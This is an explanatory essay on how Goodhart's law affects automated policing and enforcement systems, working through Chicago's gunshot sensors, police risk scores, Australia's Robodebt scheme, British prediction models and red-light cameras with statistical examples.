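# Goodhart's Law in Automated Policing: How Systems Built to Prevent a Measured Harm Cause Other Harms

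## What automated policing systems measure, and what they are meant to prevent

Automated policing is the use of software to decide, or largely decide, where, when and against whom an authority enforces a rule. A program may rank streets for patrol, score people for their risk of violence, detect gunfire, photograph speeding cars, or compare the income a benefit claimant declared with the income on a tax record. Authorities buy these programs to reduce harms such as murder or road injury, but software can rarely measure the harm directly, so it uses a measurable substitute. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that such a measure tends to lose its connection with what people cared about once they use it to guide their decisions. In policing, the result can be a lot of activity that has no effect on the original harm, and sometimes a new, unintended harm.

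Chicago's gunshot sensors are a simple example. ShotSpotter, sold by the company SoundThinking, is a network of microphones on buildings and street lights. Software flags bangs that resemble gunfire and computes where each one came from, using the times at which the sound reached different microphones. A company employee then plays back the recording. If the employee judges the noise to be gunfire, the police receive an alert, typically within a minute of the bang, according to VerBruggen (2025), in *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate*, an evidence review for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank. Chicago wanted fewer shootings and more arrests of the people responsible, but the system counted bangs. The criminologist Eric Piza, whose team evaluated the sensors in Chicago and Kansas City with federal funding, reported the results in Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun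 Violence — from Chicago*. Chicago officers answering alerts stopped their cars closer to the gunfire than officers answering 911 calls, and police recovered more illegal guns in the districts with sensors. But shootings did not fall, and the police did not solve a larger share of gun crimes.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) provides the usual vocabulary for the gap between what a system measures and what it is meant to prevent. In policing, the *goal* is to reduce a particular harm, whether or not anyone can measure that harm. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity the system acts on in place of the goal. In the paper's notation, a regulator cares about G(s), the true value of a state of the world s, but can compute only M(s), so it sets a cut-off c and accepts the states where M(s) ≥ c. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly an agency chooses its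 actions for their effect on the proxy, and it increases as the cut-off rises. A department that acts on the top 1% of risk scores applies far more optimisation pressure than one that acts on the top half.

| System | Goal (less of this harm) | Proxy (what the software acts on) |
|---|---|---|
| Place-based patrol prediction | Burglary, robbery and other street crime | Past recorded crimes in each small area |
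| Personal risk scores | Shootings and other serious violence | A score computed from arrests and other police records |
| Gunshot sensors | Shootings | Bangs that software and a reviewer classify as gunfire |
| Traffic cameras | Deaths and injuries on the road | Vehicles over the speed limit or past a red light |
| Automated benefit enforcement | Money lost to fraud and overpayment | A mismatch between two databases |

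In some of these pairs, the measure is much more closely linked to the harm than in others. Speed affects how badly a crash injures people, so a camera that slows traffic acts on a cause of the harm. A mismatch between two databases may mean fraud, or it may mean that an employer reported a year's wages where the claimant reported a fortnight's.

The police records behind patrol maps and risk scores contain both *reported incidents*, which a member of the public told the police about, and *discovered incidents*, which an officer was there to see. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the legal scholar Rashida Richardson said that crime data contain only what people report or police identify, and that a heavier police presence in poorer, non-white neighbourhoods produces more stops and arrests there, and so more data.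 Reports from the public are also biased. Charlotte Gill, of George Mason University, told the same workshop that people who come to trust the police may report more, so a programme that works can appear to raise crime. Patrol software such as PredPol forecasts crime from whatever mixture of reported and discovered incidents a department's past records contain.

A gunshot alert from a microphone is not a reported or discovered incident until somebody checks it. The Chicago Office of Inspector General, in *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), reproduced an officer's account of one such check. Officers responded to an alert for a single round, saw a man walk out from the side of a building, patted him down and arrested him for a small amount of crack cocaine. The gunshot alert thus led to a drug offence being entered in the city's records.

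### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The social scientist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social indicators. He wrote that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The best-known wording is a 1997 paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Many writers, including Thomas (2019) in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, now give Strathern's sentence as Goodhart's law itself.

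Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern make different claims. Goodhart's concerns inference. A central bank notices that two quantities move together and sets policy by one of them, and the pattern then breaks down because the rules have changed, even if nobody cheats. Campbell's concerns corruption of both the number and the institution behind it, as when a police commander records burglaries as lost property. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, draws much the same distinction and thinks Campbell probably saw the problem first, although the Campbell paper he cites dates from 1979. Strathern's paraphrase omits both the mechanism and the hedging. Goodhart wrote "tend to" and Campbell wrote of more and less, whereas in Strathern's version the measure simply stops being good. That is too strong for policing, since a speed reading does not become worthless as soon as a city starts issuing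 fines based on it.

### Faults that resemble proxy failure

Policing software can do damage for reasons that have little to do with proxies, and the remedies are different.

A bug is a departure from the design. If a clock fault in a gunshot detector placed every shot one street too far north, officers would search the wrong street until an engineer repaired the clock. Ordinary inaccuracy occurs when the code works as designed but the world is noisy, so the detector classifies some fireworks as gunshots. Deliberate misuse needs a person with a motive, such as an officer who looks up a former partner's car in a number-plate database. Some systems have no proxy problem because their goals are bad from the start, such as a program that picks out people at lawful demonstrations so that the state can punish them.

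Manheim also describes cases in which the people who set the goal want different things and no measure could serve them all. This was partly true in Chicago, where supporters defended the gunshot sensors first as a way to solve crimes and later as a way to get first aid to victims. At a June 2026 council committee meeting covered in CBS News' *Johnson administration tells Chicago City Council finding ShotSpotter replacement*, Alderwoman Rossana Rodriguez Sanchez asked for "clarity on what is it that we want this technology to do".

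One way to sort most cases is to ask whether the harm would shrink if the system pushed less hard on the same measure. That could mean answering a gunshot alert when a car is free, instead of ahead of other emergencies. Almost any harm shrinks when a system does less, so the lost benefits matter too. With a bug or ordinary inaccuracy, halving the number of responses roughly halves both the mistakes and the successes, and the next response is as likely to go wrong as the last. In a proxy failure, the last stretch of effort does more harm than good, so easing off leaves people better off overall. Misuse depends on the officer's motive, which changing a threshold does not affect. Easing off also helps when the goal itself is bad. Imagining a perfect measure distinguishes this case from a proxy failure, because it would cure a proxy failure but make a bad goal more dangerous.

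### How an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms

When the harm is rare, ordinary inaccuracy can look a lot like proxy failure. Suppose a city's microphones pick up 100,000 bangs, of which 100 are gunshots and the rest are fireworks, engines and building work. A detector that flags 97% of the gunshots and only 0.5% of the 99,900 harmless bangs will produce 97 correct alerts and about 500 false ones. Only about 16% of its alerts are real, although it has classified 99.5% of all the sounds correctly.

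The general formula is

share of alerts that are real = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

where b is the *base rate* (how common the harm is among all the cases the system examines), s is the share of real cases the detector flags, and f is the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. With the same s and f, a base rate of 1 in 100 would make 66% of alerts real, and 1 in 10 would make it 96%. The break-even point is about 1 in 195. If gunshots are rarer than that among the bangs, most alerts are false.

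A human reviewer should help, because the reviewer hears only the recordings the software has flagged, and gunfire is much more common among those than among all recordings. If the reviewer had the same error rates as the software, and their errors were independent of the software's, about 97% of the alerts they confirmed would be real. But the errors are probably not independent, because a firework that the software mistakes for a gunshot will often sound like one to a person.

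The 97% and 0.5% are based on figures from the company's website. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2024) quotes those figures but warns that nobody had tested them independently, so they should not be treated as real values of s and f in the formula. VerBruggen notes that a company-commissioned analysis, which found accuracy above 97%, relied on errors that client police forces had reported. An alert that led officers to an empty street would therefore count as correct unless somebody could show that it was wrong.

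### Gunshot detection in Chicago

Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract with ShotSpotter in August 2018 and extended it in late 2020. The sensors covered 12 of the city's 22 police districts. In August 2021 the inspector general published a review of what officers had found when they answered alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers had recorded an outcome for 41,830 of the 50,176 alerts, and in 4,556 cases the outcome was evidence of a gun-related crime. That is 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. The review's summary confuses the two percentages, as do press accounts. The most common entry, with 29,480 cases, was a catch-all code for "other police service".

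An alert can be correct even if police find no evidence of gunfire: a shooter may use a revolver, which leaves no casings, or pick the casings up, or the officers may miss them in the dark. Comparing the review's 9.1% with the 16% in the worked example therefore does not show that nine alerts in ten were false. Deborah Witzburg, then Chicago's deputy inspector general for public safety, said in the press release *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021) that the study was "not about technological accuracy, it's about operational value". Other cities have tried to separate the alerts where police found nothing from those they could prove were mistaken. In New York, by VerBruggen's account, the city comptroller examined 940 alerts from June 2023. Police confirmed 122 as shootings, classed 47 as unfounded and could not settle 771, so the share that were real gunfire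 could be anywhere from 13% to 95%. An analysis in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, found evidence of gunfire for 43% of alerts and proof of error for 1%.

The same uncertainty affects the claim, often cited by both sides of the debate, that only 12% of gunfire prompts a 911 call. The economists Jillian Carr and Jennifer Doleac calculated that figure in 2016 by treating ShotSpotter detections as the record of gunfire. If many of those detections were fireworks, residents report a larger share of actual gunfire than 12%.

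A low yield of evidence is therefore not proxy failure, but two other findings come closer to it. The inspector general's staff read a sample of 72 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match any alert by event number. In 10 of them, officers cited the general frequency of alerts in the area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone. One of the 10 led to an arrest. In another, a man swore at passing officers, who saw something heavy in his hoodie pocket, reasoned that the area had many alerts, and patted him down. He had no weapon. Officers were using the number of alerts in an area as evidence about whoever was on the street there, which is a second proxy based on the first. The sample is far too small to show how often this happened across the city.

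The firmer finding is that police responded more slowly to other emergencies after gunshot sensors went live. Chicago gave gunshot alerts the same top priority as its most urgent 911 calls. Topper and Ferrazares compared how response times changed in districts where the sensors went live with how they changed elsewhere over the same period. In the published version (2026), they report that for calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%. The arrival figure is less reliable than the dispatch figure because about 45% of arrival times were missing from the police data.

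VerBruggen raises a fair objection to the size of this effect, since the alerts consumed some 75 officer-hours a day, or about 12 minutes per officer per month across the whole force. According to the 2024 draft, however, the load was uneven, with alerts clustered in the evening and at night. The delay in dispatch was 27% on days when a district had fewer officers than usual, against 14% on better-staffed days. On the day shift, the effect on arrival times was close to zero. Each additional alert in a district was associated with about 6 more seconds before dispatch and 8 more before arrival, averaged over that district's top-priority calls that day.

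A correct alert ties up a car just as a false one does, so better microphones would not have solved this problem. Giving some alerts lower priority might have. According to VerBruggen's figures for the system's last nine months, only about a quarter of more than 33,000 alerts had a matching 911 call, but that quarter accounted for roughly 400 of the 500 guns police recovered and all but 8 of the 160 cases in which officers gave first aid to a gunshot victim. An evaluation in Durham, North Carolina, suggested a lower priority for alerts of one or two shots with no accompanying call. Chicago could have done the same and freed many cars. Help would have been slower for people like the victims in those eight cases, and nobody knows how many of them would have died.

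Mayor Brandon Johnson had campaigned against the contract and let it lapse over the objections of most of the city council. The alerts stopped on September 23, 2024. Type Investigations (2024), working with the newspaper South Side Weekly, reported that the system had also routinely missed shootings inside its coverage area. VerBruggen estimates that it missed about 20% of outdoor gunfire, some of which may have come from small-calibre or silenced guns.

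Chicago's ShotSpotter shutdown was a rough test of what happens when police respond to fewer gunshot alerts. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* compared the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025 and found that responses to urgent non-gunshot calls became 2.36 minutes faster in areas that used to have sensors and 1.10 minutes faster elsewhere. The difference of a minute and a quarter is about what the earlier study would predict. The project gave more prominence to a figure of 4.2 minutes, which compares the half-years before and after the shutdown. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* objected that this figure had no control group. The article accepted studying non-gunshot calls on their own but criticized the researchers for disclosing only in fine print that they had left out gunshot calls. CBS News reported that the researchers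 did not conclude that removing ShotSpotter caused the improvement.

Another group at the same university, the University of Chicago Crime Lab, viewed the sensors more favourably. Its op-ed *Researchers* (2024) argued that the sensors had brought gunshot victims faster first aid, and an alderman quoted in FOX Chicago's *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* said the Crime Lab estimated that they saved 85 lives a year. That seems high. At the 2024 rate, it would be nearly two in five of the victims whom officers aided after an alert, though quicker ambulances might account for some of the lives saved. The system cost about $9 million a year, and US transport officials value one life saved at almost $14 million, so saving one life a year would cover the cost. Piza's estimates for Chicago are not precise enough to rule out an effect that small.

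In November 2026, more than 72% of voters in a non-binding Chicago referendum backed the return of gunshot detection. Two weeks later the council voted 43 to 7 to press for a new contract, according to CBS News' *Chicago City Council seeks to force Mayor Brandon Johnson's hand*. Johnson replied that he would wait for a pilot programme to test whether the technology works.

### Four forms of the Goodhart effect

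A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising a proxy weakens or reverses its link to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant classify these effects by what breaks the link. In the *regressional* form, selecting the cases with the highest scores also selects many whose scores are inflated by error. In the *extremal* form, hard selection pushes the system outside the range in which anyone had checked that the proxy tracked the goal. A *causal* effect occurs when the authority's own intervention breaks the link, as when answering every gunshot alert leaves no car for the next emergency. An *adversarial* effect occurs when other people pursuing their own aims break the link, such as drivers who brake for the camera and then speed up again.

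## Acting on the highest scores: noise and extreme cases

The regressional and extremal forms of Goodhart's Law can appear whenever an agency ranks cases by a proxy and acts on the highest-scoring ones, even if nobody cheats and police activity changes nothing in the city.

### Why a watch list disappoints

Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional form of Goodhart's Law with the equation M = G + noise. On a police watch list, M is a person's risk score and G is how dangerous that person actually is. The noise is whatever makes the two differ, such as an arrest for something the person did not do or an assault that nobody reported.

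Suppose a force scores 100,000 residents, and each score is the resident's real danger plus noise. Real danger averages 50 points, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 10. The noise averages zero, also has a standard deviation of 10, and is unrelated to the danger. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The force puts the 1,000 highest scorers on its list. Their scores average 88, but their real danger averages 69.

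The gap arises because moderately dangerous people greatly outnumber very dangerous ones. About 2,300 residents have a real danger above 70, and only about 135 are above 80. A score of 90 therefore usually reflects a real danger in the 60s or 70s plus a large amount of noise. The noise cancels out across the whole city, but not among people the force selected for their high scores.

The list is still useful. Its members are well above the city's average, and even a list of 1,000 people chosen with a perfect measure would have an average danger of only 77. But only about 270 of the people on the force's list are among the city's 1,000 most dangerous residents. If the force cuts the list to 100 names, the average score rises to 98 and the average danger to 74, and the scores exaggerate the danger by more than they did on the longer list.

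A statistician could correct the scores by halving each one's distance from 50, because half of the variation in them is noise. The correction would matter to a force that sends officers to the home of anyone who scores above 85. It would not change who is on a list of the highest scorers unless some people's scores were noisier than others'. Scores are likely to be noisier for people with only one or two entries on file.

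Noise can also make a useless programme look successful. If officers visit all 1,000 people and the force scores them again a year later with fresh noise, their average score falls from 88 to 69 even if the visits had no effect. To find out whether the visits worked, the force would have to compare them with similar people whom officers did not visit.

### When a stricter list is worse

In this example, the people on a stricter list are always more dangerous on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, asked when that stops being true. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when optimizing the measure further becomes useless, and *strong* when it does damage. To tell the two apart, they look at the correlation between M and G among the top fraction α of cases by score. A correlation of 1 means the score and the danger move together perfectly,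 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means higher scores go with less danger.

Their answer depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. Normal errors have a thin tail. An error beyond four standard deviations is about 700 times rarer than one beyond two. With normal errors and a normal goal, the correlation inside the selected group shrinks extremely slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/√(2 ln(1/α)), and never turns negative. In the watch-list example, it is 0.71 across the whole city, 0.30 among the top 1,000 and 0.25 among the top 100.

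A power law has a much heavier tail. Doubling the size of an error makes it rarer by the same factor, however large the error is. Police records could plausibly produce errors like this. A clerk who merges the files of two men with the same name might add one or sixty wrong arrests to a harmless person's record.

Suppose real danger runs from 0 to 100, errors follow a power law, and the force lists everyone who scores above 1,000. Nobody can reach that level on real danger alone, so every name on the list is there because of a huge error. A completely harmless person needs an error of at least 1,000, and the most dangerous person in the city needs one of at least 900. With power-law errors, those that clear a high bar overshoot it by an amount proportional to the height of the bar. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula for the average score of listed people with real danger g, when the cut-off is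 m, is

average score = m + (m − g) / (β − 2)

where β sets how heavy the tail is (a smaller β means a heavier tail). With β = 3.5, the harmless people on the list average 1,667 and the most dangerous average 1,600. Within the list, a higher score now goes with slightly less danger. As the force raises the cut-off further, the average danger of the people on the list falls back towards the average for the whole city. At that point the force might as well have drawn names at random, and it would have done better with a lower cut-off.

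El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked through several combinations of goal and error:

| Real danger | Error | As the list gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Average danger keeps rising, and the correlation fades very slowly |
| Limited range | Exponential (a tail between normal and power law) | Average danger levels off, and the correlation reaches zero |
| Limited range | Power law | Average danger rises, then falls back to the city average, and the correlation turns negative |
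| Power law | Power law, thinner tail than the danger | The score becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law, heavier tail than the danger | The correlation turns negative, but only at much stricter cut-offs |

From the heavier-tailed cases they draw a rule of thumb. If the overall correlation between score and danger is ρ, it may be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than

α = √(1/ρ² − 1)

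By their figures, the smallest group an agency can safely select is about the top 49% when the correlation is 0.9, and about the top 14% when it is 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limits are far looser with normally distributed errors. Their formula for that case suggests that a score with a correlation of 0.99 would remain a good guide until the agency was selecting about one person in 50 billion.

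The rule is too crude for a police force to apply directly. It assumes that the errors are independent of the danger, that their tail is heavier than the danger's, and that they are small overall. Even a correlation of 0.9 implies errors nearly half as large as the spread in real danger, which is not small. At the watch list's correlation of 0.71, the rule would allow no selection, yet the list works tolerably well because its errors are normal. A high score is also more likely to be deserved when the danger itself has a heavy tail, with a few people many times more dangerous than everyone else. In one of the paper's examples, with errors 1/256 the size of the spread in the goal, the damage began only when selection reached about one case in four million, whereas the rule would have set the limit at one in 256.

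No police force knows ρ, because nobody can observe real danger. Even knowing it would reveal little about the highest scores, since a correlation computed over everybody mostly reflects ordinary cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the problem with a simulated content recommender whose designers underestimate how addictive its recommendations are. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' actual satisfaction, but the setting that scored highest on the measure scored 986 for satisfaction, compared with 56,539 for the best available setting.

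Independence between goal and error is the assumption least likely to hold in policing. A harmless man who spends his evenings on a heavily patrolled corner may be arrested many times, while a careful killer may never be arrested. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption in two cases. In the first, goal and error are both normally distributed, and the conclusion hardly changes. As long as the goal varies more than the error, stricter selection keeps raising the goal even as the correlation fades to zero, an outcome they call *benign*.

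In their other case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest, as it would be if the least dangerous people had the most inflated scores. Stricter selection then drives the average danger on the list down to the lowest possible value, which is worse than choosing at random. The average reaches that value faster when the error's tail is lighter, so an agency could not prevent the collapse just by trimming the largest errors. The 2025 paper uses "strong" only for this kind of collapse and "weak" for a list whose average danger falls only to the city average, which the 2024 paper calls strong.

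Neither paper uses police data, and nobody seems to have measured how often police risk scores contain very large errors. The mathematics still gives a department reason to check its highest scorers carefully, because an extremely high score may be the result of a clerical mistake.

### Robodebt: a rule used outside its range

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways a proxy can fail in the extremal form, when a system moves outside the range where the proxy worked. In *model insufficiency*, the rule was always a simplification, and what it left out matters much more in the new range. In a *change in regime*, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes beyond some point. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.

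Australia's Robodebt scheme was a rule of this kind. The Department of Human Services ran it from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Recipients had to declare their earnings every fortnight, and the department based each payment on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office, however, held only what each employer had reported, often a single figure for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software averaged the annual figure over the fortnights of the year and compared that average with what the person had declared for each one. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported. If they could not, it demanded the money back.

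In a simplified example with invented benefit rates, a warehouse worker earns $1,200 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit. The job ends, and the worker claims benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. The benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. The worker receives $6,500 and is entitled to all of it.

The software divides annual earnings of $15,600 by 26 and gets $600 a fortnight. Somebody earning that much would have been entitled to only $250 in benefit, so the software calculates an overpayment of $250 in each of the 13 fortnights, or $3,250 in total. The scheme could also add a 10% recovery fee, which brings the demand to $3,575, although the worker owes nothing. The calculation would have been right only if the worker had earned exactly $600 in every fortnight on benefit.

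Real cases were similar. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, described a casual security guard who said he had claimed benefit only in periods when he was not working. The department demanded $3,777.43, then reduced the debt to zero after he corrected his earnings. Another debt, for a woman with three casual employers, fell from $2,203.24 to $332.21 once staff used her payslips. Another woman had left her job in November, but the tax data showed her working there all year, and she received a demand for $5,874.53 when she also owed nothing. Glenn noted that averaging sometimes worked in a recipient's favour. The department had not modelled how often it erred in each direction, or by how much.

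Most recipients who had earnings had incomes that varied during the year. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the official inquiry and summarised the results in Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with earnings, the share whose income was stable all year was under 3% for youth payments, about 5% for the main unemployment benefit, and between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. More than 80% of those with variable incomes had periods when their income differed from their own average by over $200 a fortnight.

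The department had used both data matching and averaging for years without this result, because its staff investigated a discrepancy before deciding whether there was a debt. According to Glenn, matching produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year. The department ranked them by risk and investigated only the top 20,000 or so. A compliance officer asked the person for payslips and, if that failed, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. If staff still had no fortnightly figures, they could use averaging.

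Robodebt removed the officer from that sequence. The department stopped asking employers for records, treated the tax figure as sufficient, and left recipients to disprove the debt. It planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17, nearly forty times the old annual number. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, examined how this came about. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview of the scheme. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact after receiving a letter. Some letters went to addresses people had left years before. Others reached people who logged on and confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, with no warning that the software would then average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

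This may not have been an extremal Goodhart effect, because the department expanded its selection from the 20,000 most suspicious mismatches to nearly all of them, rather than narrowing it to ever higher scores. But as in Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, the change applied the rule to cases where nobody had checked that it worked. The old process had tested only the mismatches ranked as highest risk, and only with an officer involved. The Royal Commission thought those reviews had probably already recovered most of the overpaid money for each year. The department nevertheless assumed that hundreds of thousands more mismatches would mean hundreds of thousands more debts, and the government expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years.

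Glenn's report contains the best evidence in the scheme's defence. About 20% of the people who received letters explained the mismatch and owed nothing, about the same proportion as under the manual system. Glenn objected to critics calling this an error rate and was satisfied that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. But the 20% could include only people who answered, which weakens the comparison. Anyone who never saw the letter stayed in the other 80%, whether or not they owed anything. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady.

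The government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019. It later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion, according to the Royal Commission's overview. A Senate committee had earlier estimated, in *Accountability and justice*, that the department raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The scheme was meant to recover public money, but building, running and unwinding it cost an estimated $971 million, for a net cost of about $565 million. Bill Shorten, the minister responsible for government services when the inquiry reported, quoted these figures from the inquiry in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*. The Royal Commission also described families who received demands at Christmas, and press reports of a young man's suicide.

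The bad proxy explains only part of what happened. Benefit law required the department to use actual fortnightly income, and government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people it investigated. Honest officials might have stopped the scheme before it started, or at least in early 2017, when newspapers were already reporting the false debts. But the errors came from averaging income, so the same software would have sent the warehouse worker the same demand even if officials had acted in good faith.

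### Personal risk scores in Chicago and south-west England

In 2013, Chicago's police department began piloting the Strategic Subject List, a watch list that ranked people by their risk of involvement in gun violence, at first largely using shared arrests that linked them to homicide victims. *Predictions put into practice* (2016), by Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the research organisation RAND, compared the 426 people on the first list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were neither more nor less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that some officers had used the list as a source of suspects.

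This result fits the regressional account but does not prove it, because officers had little guidance on what to do about the people on the list, so even perfect scores might not have saved anyone. Later versions scored several hundred thousand people on a scale from 0 to 500. The department abandoned the programme in November 2019.

The police in Avon and Somerset, a region of south-west England that includes Bristol, used scoring much more extensively. In June 2026 Wilding and Burgess reported, in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, that the force had created at least 23 models, which covered risks from burglary to going missing. The reporters obtained more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 of the models and gave them to Eticas, a company that audits algorithms. Eticas concluded that most of the models had low precision, meaning that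 a large share of their flags were wrong. For more than three years, fewer than one in ten people flagged by the burglary model went on to offend.

The force replied that it had never deployed the burglary model and that an automated audit had kept scoring an old file. Few people commit burglary, and a low base rate tends to produce low precision even without unusual noise. The burglary figure is therefore weak evidence of a Goodhart effect and no evidence that the police visited the wrong people.

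The model behind the force's Offender Management App, which was designed to hold data on about 300,000 people, did much better. Audit data that the force released in July 2025 indicate that three in four of the people it flagged did offend, but that it found only one in three of those who offended. These figures suggest that a force can act on high scores without mostly picking out noise, at least when the outcome is fairly common. But they don't measure how serious the offences were, so a model with this record could still be poor at finding the people who will seriously hurt someone.

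Bristol's use of a model to find children at risk of sexual exploitation is closer to Robodebt. The police and the city council built it from police records and from council and other public data on matters such as school absence and mental health. A charity supplied anonymised data on 1,000 children known to have been abused, and the model looked for children who resembled them. Gary Davies, who ran the joint team, told Wilding and Burgess that staff already knew most of what the model produced. That is a modest result, but it does mean that the high scores identified the right children.

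The police then wanted to score children across all five council areas in the region, but they could not get data-sharing agreements with the other councils. They therefore dropped Bristol's council data and used only their own records. Social workers soon found that vulnerable children were missing from the results. One complained that recent victims of sexual offences had lower scores than people who had committed burglaries. In 2023, an independent review by Social Finance attributed the decline in the scores' quality to the loss of the council data, and Bristol stopped using the scores at around the same time.

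As in Australia, officials extended a method to far more people and in doing so removed the information that had made it work. A simpler explanation is that the model got worse because it had less data. The reviewers could not investigate the cause further because nobody could find the source code or a list of the variables. Davies said staff had never relied on the scores, so the change may have done little harm. One worker described methodically checking the 30 names the system produced, then largely giving up because it took so much time.

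### A coding error that looked like success

The British tool Most Serious Violence failed for a different reason. It was part of a government-funded project, the National Data Analytics Solution, and scored people on how likely they were to commit a gun or knife crime within two years. Early tests put its accuracy in the high 70s, but developers then found a coding error in the definition of the training data, and the corrected figure was below 20%, according to Futurism's summary of documents obtained by Wired. The police stopped developing the tool before ever using it.

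This was a bug, not a Goodhart effect. The accuracy figure was wrong before any officer had acted on a score, and acting on fewer or more of the scores would not have corrected it. Once the developers fixed the code, the correct figure showed that the tool did not work. Debugging would not correct the watch list of 1,000 names, because its top scores exaggerate the danger even though the software works as its designers intended.

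Bugs and selection can combine, though. Police forces test many tools and take forward the ones with the best results, so if a mistake in testing inflates a tool's measured accuracy, that tool is more likely to be approved than an equally good one tested properly. The force is choosing software the way it chooses names for a watch list, by taking the highest scores, and it should expect the chosen tool to do worse in use than in the test.

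## When enforcement itself breaks the link between measure and harm

A watch list changes nothing outside the station until police act on it. Once officers, cameras or fines act on people, those people behave differently, and a measure that used to track the harm may stop tracking it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the causal form of Goodhart's law. Unlike the other failures so far, it can happen even when the measure has no errors. In their example, a regulator uses a model of wind speed to decide where to build windmills. The model may be entirely correct, but building enough windmills in one place will slow the wind.

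They distinguish three routes, according to where in the causal chain the authority intervenes. It may act on a *shared cause* of the measure and the harm. Suppose late-night drinking leads to both noise complaints and assaults in a town centre, so the police use complaints as a guide to assaults. The council then makes the bars close at eleven, and both fall. But most of the remaining complaints are about building sites and most of the remaining assaults happen in people's homes, so police who keep responding to complaints will prevent very few assaults.

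An authority can also act on an *intermediary*, a step between the harm and the measure. A burglary usually enters the records only after the victim reports it. If the police replace their front desks with a long online form, fewer victims will bother, and recorded burglaries will fall even if burglars are as busy as ever. The remaining route is *metric manipulation*, in which the authority sets the measure directly. A department that starts recording shed break-ins as simple theft will have fewer burglaries the next morning. (When subordinates alter the figures to meet a target, the effect is adversarial.)

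### Red-light cameras in Houston

A red-light camera photographs vehicles that enter a junction after the light has turned red, and the city mails a fine to the registered owner. The proxy is red-light running, which can cause side-on collisions, and the goal is fewer deaths and injuries. In September 2025, 343 American communities were using the cameras, down by more than a third since 2012, according to *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers.

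Gallagher and Fisher (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks*, begin with a driver's choice when the light turns yellow. Some drivers are in what traffic engineers call the dilemma zone, too close to stop safely and too far away to get through in time without speeding up. They weigh the time saved by continuing, the expected fine, and the risk of a crash if they stop or continue. A camera raises the expected fine because it makes a ticket for running the red almost certain, when the chance of one was previously very low.

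Suppose a driver approaches a yellow light on a wet road with a lorry close behind. In this invented example, the driver values the crash risk at $5 if they brake hard and $1 if they continue. Without a camera, the driver continues. If a camera enforces a $75 fine and there is a 40% chance that the light turns red before the driver reaches it, continuing costs an extra $30 on average. The driver therefore brakes, because braking is now cheaper for them despite the larger crash risk. The benefit to cross traffic may be small, because most drivers who run a red light do so just after it changes, before the cross traffic has started to move.

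This is closest to the shared-cause route, since the decision at the yellow light affects both red-light running and crashes. It could also count as adversarial because drivers are reacting to an incentive, though they are not faking anything. They stop, as the city wanted, and some of the new crashes happen because they stopped.

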